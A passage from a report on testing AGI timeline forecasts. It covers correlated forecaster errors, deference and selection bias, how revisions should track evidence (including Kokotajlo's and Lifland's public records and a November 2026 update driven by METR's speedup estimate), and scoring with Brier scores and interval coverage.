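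A smooth forecast can still be wrong, and hazard rates may rise or fall for good reasons. The hazard of the lognormal belief used earlier rises and then slowly declines, without a spike in any year. The AI Futures Project's August figures for an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, imply a hazard of about 30% a year before 2030 and 20% a year afterwards. Halstead's more cautious figures, 60% and 80%, imply about 24% and 13%. A decline like this is plausible even without a slowdown in resources, because if no automated coder has arrived by 2030, the inputs that led to early dates were probably wrong. But figures five years apart can't reveal a spike in a single year, so checking for one requires figures for the years in between.

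The check also catches a fault that asking the same person for a year and for a probability can miss. Someone may answer consistently in both formats and still have an unexplained spike in their forecast at 2030.

### A year can depend on evidence and still be wrong

Passing all these checks shows only that different evidence would have led to a different year. The evidence may still be poor or about the wrong thing. Moravec based his 1988 prediction of AGI by 2010 on trends in computing power, and he would have chosen a later date if hardware had been improving more slowly. Anyone could inspect his assumption that machines with the brain's computing power would soon match its abilities, but 2010 passed without AGI.

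## Testing whether agreement between forecasters is evidence

The checks described so far examine one forecast at a time, but readers often rely on agreement between forecasters. Ten respected forecasters who all name 2030 may supply little more evidence for that year than one would if they studied the same chart or read one another's work.

### The effective number of forecasts

Suppose that each of *n* forecasters makes errors of the same typical size, and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*. At *r* = 0, one person's error tells you nothing about another's. At *r* = 1, everyone makes the same error. If *v* is the variance of one forecaster's error, the average of all *n* forecasts has an error variance of

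v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

An average of *m* independent forecasts has a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula this way, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler showed more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

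| Forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

If forecasts have a correlation of r = 0.7, ten or a hundred of them count as only about 1.4 independent forecasts, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / r.

Correlated errors also make a group look more precise than it is. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of six years and the correlation between errors, *r*, is 0.7. The standard deviation of the ten dates will then be only about 3.3 years (6 × √0.3). Someone who mistakes this spread for the whole error will think the average is accurate to about one year (3.3 / √10), when the true figure is 5.1 years.

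The formula applies to averages, and majority votes can behave differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes voters who all copy one answer some of the time and judge independently otherwise. If they copy 70% of the time, the correlation between their votes is 0.7, but in the other 30% of cases a hundred voters are still more reliable than ten.

Analysts can measure *r* on questions with known answers, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) does for AI systems that act as judges. Nobody can yet do this for AGI dates, but a reader can estimate *r* by splitting the forecasters' error into a part that the whole group shares, with standard deviation *s*, and a part specific to each person, with standard deviation *u*. Then r = s² / (s² + u²). If *s* is 5 years and *u* is 3.3 years, *r* is about 0.7. It is therefore useful to ask how far the whole group could be wrong together.

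### Shared data, deference and displayed medians

Many forecasts, including those from the AI Futures Model, start from METR's time horizons. If ten forecasters all assume a doubling time of 4 months and the true figure is 5.5 months, all ten will be more than a year too early, and averaging their dates won't correct the error. Kwa built his model without time horizons, so it is a better check on a horizon-based date than a second horizon-based model. But both kinds of model need an estimate of how fast computing power will grow.

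Forecasters also adopt one another's views. In mid-2024 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035. According to AI Futures Project, he no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. Anyone who cites his 2035 median as support for those people's dates counts their opinions twice. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August 2025, the day after talking with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six months earlier, he had credited an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic. Exchanging arguments can improve everyone's forecasts, but it leaves fewer independent opinions to count.

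Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's dates as independent when they all came from about ten people. A reader of his post gave an example from 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. A couple of those trusted people told him they had heard it from other smart people and from Hassabis. The reader has forgotten what the threshold was, but recalls that AI reached it about a year later. Although Hassabis was right, the people who repeated his prediction added no evidence for it.

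Deference is hard to notice in oneself. Another commenter points out that a person who hears a date along with technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded her when she just trusted the speaker. She can check by asking whether the same reasons from a stranger would have changed her estimate as much. Geoffrey Miller, also commenting on Clarke's post, describes the reverse error, in which a community dismisses a critic such as Gary Marcus and becomes *more* confident of an early date. This reaction also makes its members' errors more alike.

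Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus show users a community forecast. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people who saw others' predictions gave more strongly correlated answers, which can make the crowd less accurate. Suppose one person's estimate stays on display and ten others each report the midpoint between it and their own. If every original estimate has a typical error of six years, the average of the ten reports has a typical error of 3.1 years, compared with 1.9 if the ten had reported their own estimates. Adding more people who see the displayed estimate would not bring the error below three years. Real platforms update the displayed figure, so the effect there may be smaller.

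Crowds and individual forecasters sometimes make the same errors about AI. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmark tests, MATH and MMLU. The display of the crowd's forecast may not have caused the shared error, but anyone who took their agreement as evidence of accuracy would have been misled. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) identifies a newer risk, that many forecasters may privately consult the same AI assistant and pick up its errors without seeing one another's answers.

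### Who enters the field and who publishes

People who expect AI soon have more reason to work on it, so researchers' forecasts may be biased toward early dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates this bias from the collection of past predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used. The median AGI researcher predicted AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who predicted it several decades earlier than people outside the field. AI Impacts says the bias is probably no larger than these gaps, since wishful thinking, expertise and other causes could explain part of them.

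Selection into a field can distort the published record because groups do not publish in proportion to their size. Of the statements in the collection made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were of AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts concludes that published predictions are probably too early on average, by "roughly decades".

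Published forecasts can differ from well-informed opinion as a whole without anyone making a mistake. Suppose half of all well-informed people would say AGI is 20 years away and half would say 60, for an average of 40. If the first half are nine times as likely to join the field and publish, the average published forecast is 24 years.

The estimate rests on few predictions, and AI Impacts admits that expertise is hard to rule out as the explanation. If AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they understood the technology better, correcting for their optimism would throw away information. Lifland made such a correction in 2021, assuming that people in AI and AI safety leaned towards short timelines, and his median was 2060. He moved it to about 2050 after the benchmark results surprised him, and to 2038 by January 2024. AGI has not arrived, so 2060 could still be right, but progress came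 sooner than he expected on the narrower questions that already had answers.

Selection can also favour late dates. If optimists leave a group to work on AGI, those who remain will be too pessimistic on average. AI Impacts thinks this effect is smaller because the remaining groups are much larger than the ones the optimists join. Its surveys also underrepresent people who studied in Asia, who expect earlier dates, and probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies. But Epoch AI warns that researchers who expected early dates may have been keener to answer the 2022 survey. Because the errors could go in either direction, adding or subtracting a fixed 20 years isn't justified.

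### Interest and hype

Early dates help company leaders raise money and hire staff. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing the most often forecast the earliest dates, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. The spending may not independently confirm the forecasts, even though the companies are risking their own money. They may also invest because they fear that a rival will get there first, or because they have few comparably attractive uses for their capital. People with stakes in AI companies may also try to move prices on prediction markets, which is easiest where few others trade.

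Other people gain from late dates. A company that opposes regulation can argue that AGI is too distant to need rules, even if it gives investors an earlier date. Researchers with a rival approach gain if today's methods disappoint. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who is developing an alternative to language models, argues that they cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models, which are internal representations of how the world works.

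A forecaster's motive matters most when they give only a date. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a company's unpublished results point to AGI by 2030. The company's head would announce that date 99% of the time if the results supported it, and 80% of the time if they didn't, so the announcement raises the reader's probability only to 45%. A disinterested insider who would announce the date 90% of the time if the results supported it, and 20% of the time if they didn't, would raise it to 75%. By the same reasoning, a statement against interest is strong evidence. If the company's head announced a later date, the reader's probability would fall from 40% to 3%.

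An argument that others can check does not depend on the speaker's honesty in this way. If a company head claims that computing clusters will be large enough to run a million copies of a system by 2027, outsiders can count chips and do the division. They can likewise test LeCun's claim about world models against what language models can do. A speaker's motive still gives readers a reason to look for missing evidence, because someone with a stake in the conclusion can choose which true facts to publish. Several company heads who name the same year also deserve less combined weight because they share an incentive and so may err in the same direction.

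### RAND's claim about independent methods

Sarma and colleagues write that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal". To test this claim, the table lists what moves each method's date. It also includes two other sources of evidence that Sarma and colleagues discuss.

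| Method | What moves its date | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Researchers' impressions of recent AI systems | The same systems, and probably published forecasts |
| Prediction platforms and markets | Users' judgement, often soon after a major release | The same systems, plus surveys and models |
| Models based on computing power | Trends in hardware, spending and algorithms | Company spending and data on computing power |
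| Trend extrapolation | Computing power, benchmark scores and time horizons | The same data and the same AI systems |
| Company investment | Leaders' expectations and fear of rivals | It pays for the computing power that the models project |

None of the methods is independent of all the others. Estimates from most of them changed in response to the same event, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. That improvement is evidence, and a method that left it out would be worse, but it should count only once. If the errors of the three methods in RAND's claim had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the three together would provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent methods.

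Laplace's rule, which counts only past failures and ignores recent progress, moved the other way. Its 50% date was 2085 when calculated in 2020, and six more years without transformative AI move it to 2097. This is weak evidence for a late date, but it shows that the agreement RAND describes is among methods that take recent progress into account.

The review itself contains much of the case against calling its evidence "independent". Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can cause correlated errors. They still give their highest robustness rating to three signals (computing power, investment and the shift in timelines), although investment buys the computing power and both influence the timelines. They also cite an "independent European policy assessment" that reached a similar conclusion, but RAND published both documents,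 and Sarma and colleagues themselves say the assessment reviewed the same evidence.

The shift towards earlier dates is still some evidence. Cotra's model depends on assumptions about the brain, while surveys depend on who responds, so their agreement makes a mistake peculiar to one method less likely. But it can't reveal a mistake they share, such as overestimating how far recent progress on benchmarks carries over to other work.

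### Combining forecasts without double counting

When forecasters share evidence, a combined forecast should count it once and then add what each forecaster knows separately. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats this problem mathematically. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds that AGI will arrive by 2035. Both read a METR report that doubles the odds, and each has separate evidence that multiplies them by 1.5. Each arrives at odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Multiplying their odds together gives 9 to 1, or 90%, but this counts the METR report twice. The correct odds, which count it once, are 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

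Outsiders seldom know enough to separate the evidence this way, but they can choose a method of combining forecasts that suits the likely correlation between the forecasters' errors. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) considers two slightly overconfident experts who put the chance of an event at 70% and 80%, when its prior probability is 50%. If their errors are unrelated, the combined forecast should be 88%, higher than either expert's. If the correlation is 0.95, it should be 76%, close to a simple average. In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, treating them as independent gave much worse scores as the correlation and the number of experts rose. At a correlation of 0.5, a simple average did about as well as his full model, which makes it a sensible default for combining forecasts of AI dates.

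In a review of ten forecasts, with data from 2022, Epoch AI's staff listed five explicit models separately from five judgements and weighted each entry by how trustworthy they thought it was. They kept the lists apart because the people making judgements may already have taken the models into account. Cotra's biological anchors model is in the first list, and her personal forecast, which used that model with updated inputs, is in the second. Karnofsky's judgement also drew on several of the models. Merging the lists would have counted Cotra's model at least twice.

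Epoch AI also averaged the two lists differently. Each model starts from its own assumptions, so the staff treated its weight as the probability that those assumptions are right and took a weighted average of the models' probabilities. The published figures for 2050 give an average of 29%, made up of 0.50 × 47% for Cotra's model, 0.28 × 11% for Davidson's and small contributions from the other three. Epoch AI got 27% because it fitted curves before averaging. For the judgements, it used a weighted geometric mean of the odds, which gives 57%.

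The second list still contains some overlap. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus, and Cotra developed her model for Open Philanthropy, the funder where Karnofsky also worked. A reader can average within each of these pairs first, using Epoch AI's weights, and then give the resulting groups equal weight:

| Group | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Samotsvety | 28% | 61% |
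| Cotra and Karnofsky | 18% | 53% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% |
| All three groups, equal weight | 19% | 52% |
| Epoch AI's published average | 25% | 57% |

The regrouped figures may not be better, because equal weights raise the survey's share from 8% to a third, even though Epoch AI's staff trusted it least. But the comparison shows how much the combined forecast relies on two overlapping groups of contest forecasters, who held 63% of the weight. The forecasts are now old, and some of the forecasters have since changed their minds.

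Adding a forecast based on different evidence can improve such a list more than adding one from a forecaster with a better record. If two forecasters are each typically wrong by 5 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, their average is typically wrong by 4.9 years. Replacing one of them with someone who is typically wrong by 7 years, but for unrelated reasons, reduces the average's typical error to 4.3 years. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found a similar pattern when combining AI forecasters on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combinations used forecasters that were accurate and only weakly correlated with each other.

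To find such differences, readers need to know where each date came from. Clarke recommends that people say whose view they have adopted, or which model they put their own numbers into, instead of just saying "median 2040". Readers might then find that, of ten forecasts of 2030, six use METR's trend, three follow Kokotajlo and one uses neither. That last forecast deserves far more than a tenth of their attention.

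## Testing whether revisions follow the evidence

Readers can also test a forecast by comparing each change in its date with what the forecaster had learned since the last one. Critics often complain that the date keeps moving. After Kokotajlo's median moved past 2027, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not come this decade. Marcus added that the United States had built its AI policy on an idea without sound analysis behind it. But Kokotajlo's median in November 2025 was 2030, so he still thought AGI had a close to even chance of arriving within the decade. A year later he moved back towards 2027. To judge either change, a reader needs to know how an honest forecast should move.

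### When a date should recede

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event has a 7% chance of happening in any year, provided it has not happened before. The chance that it has still not happened after *t* years is 0.93ᵗ, which falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.93, or about 9.6 years. In January 2027 her median is therefore July 2036. If the event has not happened by January 2030, her median is July 2039. Her median moves one year later for every year that passes without the event, even though her estimate of the annual chance stays the same.

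With the lognormal belief used throughout this report, the median starts at January 2032 and moves later, slowly at first. If the forecaster learns only that the event has not happened, the median moves to March 2032 after one year, December 2033 after three and March 2036 after five.

A median that stays the same can therefore need more explanation than one that moves later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. If his forecast had the same spread as the lognormal example, two years without AGI would have pushed the median into the second half of 2028. Either he was in effect forecasting faster progress than before, or he had not revisited the number.

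### How far an honest forecast should move

Because medians drift in this way, the test works better on the probability of a fixed event. The forecaster with the 7% hazard rate gives the event a 51.6% chance of happening by the end of 2036. Her probability will fall to 48.0% if the event doesn't happen in the next year and rise to 100% if it does. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is 0.93 × 48.0% + 0.07 × 100% = 51.6%, the same as her current probability.

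This forecaster's possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, should average zero. If she expects to be at 60% next month on average, she already has reasons to say 60% today. People often state the principle as "you should not be able to predict the direction of your next revision". Taken literally, that is too strong, because she knows that a small fall is much more likely than a large rise.

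The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a test from this requirement. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For an honest forecaster,

average movement = average fall in p(1 − p)

For a single revision from p₀ to p₁, if the average of p₁ is p₀, both sides equal the average of p₁² minus p₀². Adding up the revisions gives the general rule.

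Suppose a forecaster's estimate goes from 20% to 40%, then to 30% and 50%. Her movement is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.09. Under the rule, her uncertainty should on average fall by the same amount. Instead it has risen by 0.09, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so she seems to be reacting to noise.

But the rule holds on average across all possible outcomes, and a single path can depart from it by luck. Suppose someone else at 20% is waiting for a test result that has a 40% chance of taking her to 50% and a 60% chance of taking her to zero, so her expected forecast after the test is still 20%. If the result is favourable, her movement is 0.09 and her uncertainty rises by 0.09, as on the suspicious path. If it is unfavourable, her movement is 0.04 and her uncertainty falls by 0.16. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes give an average movement of 0.06 and an average fall in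 uncertainty of 0.06, as the rule requires.

The test becomes useful with dozens of forecasts from the same person. Too much movement relative to the fall in uncertainty then points to overreacting to news, and too little points to reacting too slowly. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 10% in four equal steps has a movement of only 0.04, while her uncertainty falls by 0.16. If most of her forecasts follow this pattern, she is responding to news late, and others could have predicted the direction of her revisions.

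### Two public records

Few forecasters publish enough of their past forecasts for others to check whether their revisions follow the evidence. AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median years for AGI, along with whatever reasons they wrote down or remember.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | AGI median | Reason on record | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kokotajlo | 2070 | Starting point | |
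| Early 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2050 | None | |
| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | None | |
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo | 2029 | None | |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year | |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about benchmarks | Changed judgement |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | Conversation with Greenblatt | Changed judgement |
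| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | New data |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | None | |
| 2021 | Lifland | 2060 | Starting point | |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2050 | Unexpectedly high scores on two benchmarks | New data |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 | Forgotten |
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines | Forgotten |
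| December 2024 | Lifland | 2032 | Early output of a new model, and high RE-Bench scores | Model and new data |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | Two finished versions of that model | Model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Errors found in the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down | Corrected model and new data |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | First results of the next model | Model |

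The largest revisions are the least explained. Lifland's median moved 25 years earlier between 2021 and mid-2024. The benchmark scores account for ten of those years, and he no longer remembers exactly what caused the other 15. Kokotajlo's moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022 without a stated reason. GPT-3, which appeared in 2020 between his forecasts of 2050 and 2030, is an obvious possible reason. The record is also unclear about whether he joined OpenAI early or late in 2022, which matters for judging whether his new colleagues influenced him.

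Some of the early entries also refer to other events. The group inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 and 2050 from the 30% and 40% chances he gave human-level AI by 2040. In November 2020, he instead gave a 50% chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, so part of the 20-year drop that year may come from the change of event.

Lifland's later changes look better documented but are less informative about AI. His median was 2035 in mid-2024, then moved to 2032, 2031 and 2033 before returning to 2035 by November 2025. All four changes relied at least partly on the group's own models, and the July correction removed programming errors that had helped to produce the earlier dates. He was right to correct them, but a reader who treated each change as news about AI would have been misled by errors in the group's code.

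The movement test can be applied roughly to this detour. If each of his beliefs has a sigma of 0.9 and a bare year means the middle of that year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 goes from 28% to 40%, 46%, 34% and then 24%. The movement is 0.042, while uncertainty falls by 0.019. Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty, as one would expect from a faulty model, but the excess is small and comes from one path with an assumed spread.

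Kokotajlo's record has the opposite pattern. His first four changes were towards earlier dates and the next four towards later ones. If the direction of each change were a coin toss, eight changes would contain at most one reversal about 6% of the time. This hints that he adjusts too slowly, but it isn't strong evidence, because medians move later just because time passes, and his "2030" in November 2025 may already have meant December 2030.

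Early in 2025, work on the same model moved Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2028 and Lifland's from 2032 to 2031. This convergence counts in favour of both forecasters, because evidence should often bring people's estimates closer together. For example, a measured doubling time of four months should push back the forecast of someone who assumed three months and bring forward the forecast of someone who assumed seven. If both men had simply been following the mood around them, they would more likely have moved in the same direction.

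### Three events with different dates

Since January 2026, the group's headlines have featured the automated coder, AGI and the superhuman AI researcher in turn. Readers who compare successive headlines can easily mistake the time between two different milestones for a change in the group's forecast.

| Event | Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
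| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Automated coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | – | – | About the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | – | – | About 2030 | 2027 |
| AGI (top-expert-dominating AI) | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – | – |
| AGI (top-expert-dominating AI) | Lifland | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – | – |

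Comparing Lifland's AGI date of January 2035 with his "2027" in November would show a change of more than seven years. But his date for the superhuman AI researcher alone moved by about three years, and Kokotajlo's by one or two. The six forecasters in the November update give AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The forecasters' uncertainty around their August medians also varied widely. Lifland and colleagues published 10th-to-90th percentile ranges for the automated coder. Kokotajlo's range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070, and Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, with a median of January 2029. A surprise of the same size should therefore have changed Kokotajlo's forecast less than the other two.

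AI Futures Project reports that, to avoid steering its August results, its members tried to choose their inputs without looking at the dates these produced, though Lifland saw the output of a simplified model before setting his. They concede that they may still have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the extra speed from AI coding tools was doubling about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the group's simple formula, that change moves the forecast for the automated coder from November 2027 to May 2028.

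### What moved the date in November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* appeared on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic and less than three months after the August forecasts. METR had estimated a 1.9-fold speedup and guessed that 80% of the extra 0.9 was due to AI. That comes to 0.72, so Lifland and colleagues put the speedup due to AI at 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

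This reversed an earlier revision. The group had moved its dates later in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), largely because it assumed less early help from AI in the new model. METR's estimate suggests that this assumption was too cautious.

To turn the speedup into a date, the group used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
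| Extend the speedup that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained with each point of test score | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they all use data from one company. The staff reports are the least rigorous of these data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's figure came from informal polls and interviews, in which people using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with an older model, they had reported half that.

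The February 2027 date comes from discarding most of Kokotajlo's simulations, since few had a speedup of 1.7 so soon. In those that remain, AI tended to be a good researcher already by the autumn. When the group also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions had slower growth.

METR's estimate is stronger evidence of a large speedup if METR would rarely report such a figure when the true speedup is small. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a large speedup a 4% chance, and METR would detect a real one 90% of the time. If METR would also report a large speedup 10% of the time when the true speedup is small, her probability rises to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.096), or 27%. If that error rate is only 1%, it rises to 79%.

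Outsiders can hardly estimate that error rate. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material proprietary and said it could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. Critics also point out that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and finds the implications alarming, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

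The November revision therefore began with new data, but the group relied on a judgement that readers cannot inspect to get from those data to the date. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the speedup due to AI would be 1.45. If AI still accounted for 80% but METR had found 1.3 for total progress, its own lower plausible figure, the speedup due to AI would be 1.24. The revision would be easier to judge if the group published the date that each of these numbers would have produced.

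Suppose that in August Lifland gave a superhuman AI researcher a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which is plausible given his other figures. A rise to 50% is a movement of 0.35² = 0.12. A forecast that starts at 15% should average a total movement of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.13 over its whole life, so a single report accounted for nearly all of the expected movement. But a forecaster who starts at 15% and updates correctly still has up to a 30% chance of reaching 50% at some point (15 / 50), so a jump like this doesn't prove that he overreacted.

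### Could the revision have come earlier?

thezvi thinks the November revisions went in the right direction but mostly repaired an earlier failure to update, and that forecasters should have made many of them months before. Six weeks before METR's report, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes, Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

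This is the right kind of objection, because if it was foreseeable in late September that METR would confirm Anthropic's figures, forecasters should have moved most of the way then. In their defence, a company's estimate of its own progress is weaker evidence than an outside investigation, and Anthropic's published figures did not settle how much of the acceleration AI had caused. The group also publishes roughly once a quarter, so a member could have changed his mind in September without publishing the change. thezvi says he had made his major changes before the report and only minor ones afterwards. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so his complaint about lateness does not come from wanting an even earlier date.

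The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicly made a similar change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By mid-November he expected it by 2030. His reasons include METR's report and AI's progress in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics. He gives his earlier estimate from memory, so the exact size of the change is unknown. He also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the research, so his new date is only partly independent of the group's.

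Forecasters sometimes revise their dates without new evidence. In the comments on the April update from AI Futures Project, one reader placed his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, thought about it more carefully and then reported slightly longer timelines. He remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A forecaster who doesn't know how large such changes are will mistake some of them for responses to new evidence.

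### When a crowd's median moves

The median on a public site such as Metaculus can move later while many well-known forecasters move their estimates earlier. Users may have changed their minds, but the site may also have attracted different users. If 60 people say 2029 and 40 say 2040, the median is 2029. If 30 newcomers then say 2040, the median becomes 2040 although nobody has revised anything. A fair comparison of forecasts made in two different years would use only people who answered both times.

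The forecasts being compared must also be about the same event. Metaculus has asked about "weakly general AI" and about human-machine intelligence parity, which are different milestones. In 2020 Lifland's median for weakly general AI was 2041, and he thinks his date for AGI was probably later. People can also interpret the same question differently. When Kokotajlo answered the parity question in 2018, he had in mind something like top-expert-dominating AI, although the question's conditions could be met earlier. Before interpreting a change in the Metaculus median, a reader should compare the question's wording and resolution rules on both dates and check whether users have begun to read them differently.

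### Writing down the next revision

A forecaster can make her future revisions testable by recording what would move her date, in which direction and how far. Suppose that in January 2027 someone holds the lognormal belief about an automated coder, with a 40% chance by the end of 2030. She expects new measurements of the 80% time horizon in the summer and writes:

| Doubling time since January | Chance of this result | New chance of an automated coder by the end of 2030 | New median |
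|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months | 25% | 60% | March 2030 |
| Three to six months | 50% | 40% | January 2032 |
| Over six months | 25% | 20% | July 2035 |

The new probabilities average 40%, as they should. If she thought the three results had chances of 50%, 35% and 15%, they would average 47%, and she should say 47% now. The check has to use probabilities, because the medians in the table average June 2032 even though nothing is wrong with the plan. (For simplicity they keep the original spread and ignore the months that pass before summer.)

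Writing down expectations also makes errors easier to find. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares new results with an earlier prediction that AI's 50% time horizon would be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The actual ratio seems to be around 20. The post acknowledges the error and revises its forecast towards faster progress this year. On those tasks alone, the fivefold difference amounts to 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at four months per doubling. A forecast date for all software work should move by less, because the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

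Each entry in such a record needs the date, the exact event being forecast, the probabilities for two or three fixed years and the reason for any change. The forecaster should write down the reason the same day. In a month without important news, she can also answer the same questions again before looking at her old answers. If her median still moves by eight months, a later revision of six months is no larger than her ordinary wavering.

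## Testing the forecast against events so far

A forecaster can revise her date promptly and for good reasons and still be wrong. Nobody can score the date until transformative AI arrives or the date passes, and the years before then provide little evidence about whether it is right. The lognormal belief used throughout this report puts a 3.7% chance on transformative AI arriving in 2027. A year without it would be only slight evidence against the forecast, and a forecaster who said "never" would get a perfect score for that year.

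Forecasters test a target year by scoring shorter-term predictions from the same person or method, such as predictions of next year's test results or company revenues. A good record on these supports the target year only if choosing that year requires the same kind of judgement.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The usual measure for a probability is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

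The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a person who believes an event has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.33 if she says 90%.

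A real example comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which analyses a survey of 421 people by the AI Digest. Three of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose:

| Rating | Median forecast | Did OpenAI raise it? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
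| Chemical, biological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and the one about biological weapons accounts for most of the total. Many respondents doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

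Forecasters usually give a range for dates and quantities, which can be tested by *interval coverage*, the share of ranges that contain the true value. About eight in ten of a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain it. With only ten ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster will still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time by chance. The width of the ranges also matters, since a range from 2027 to 2200 is easy to get right but useless for planning.

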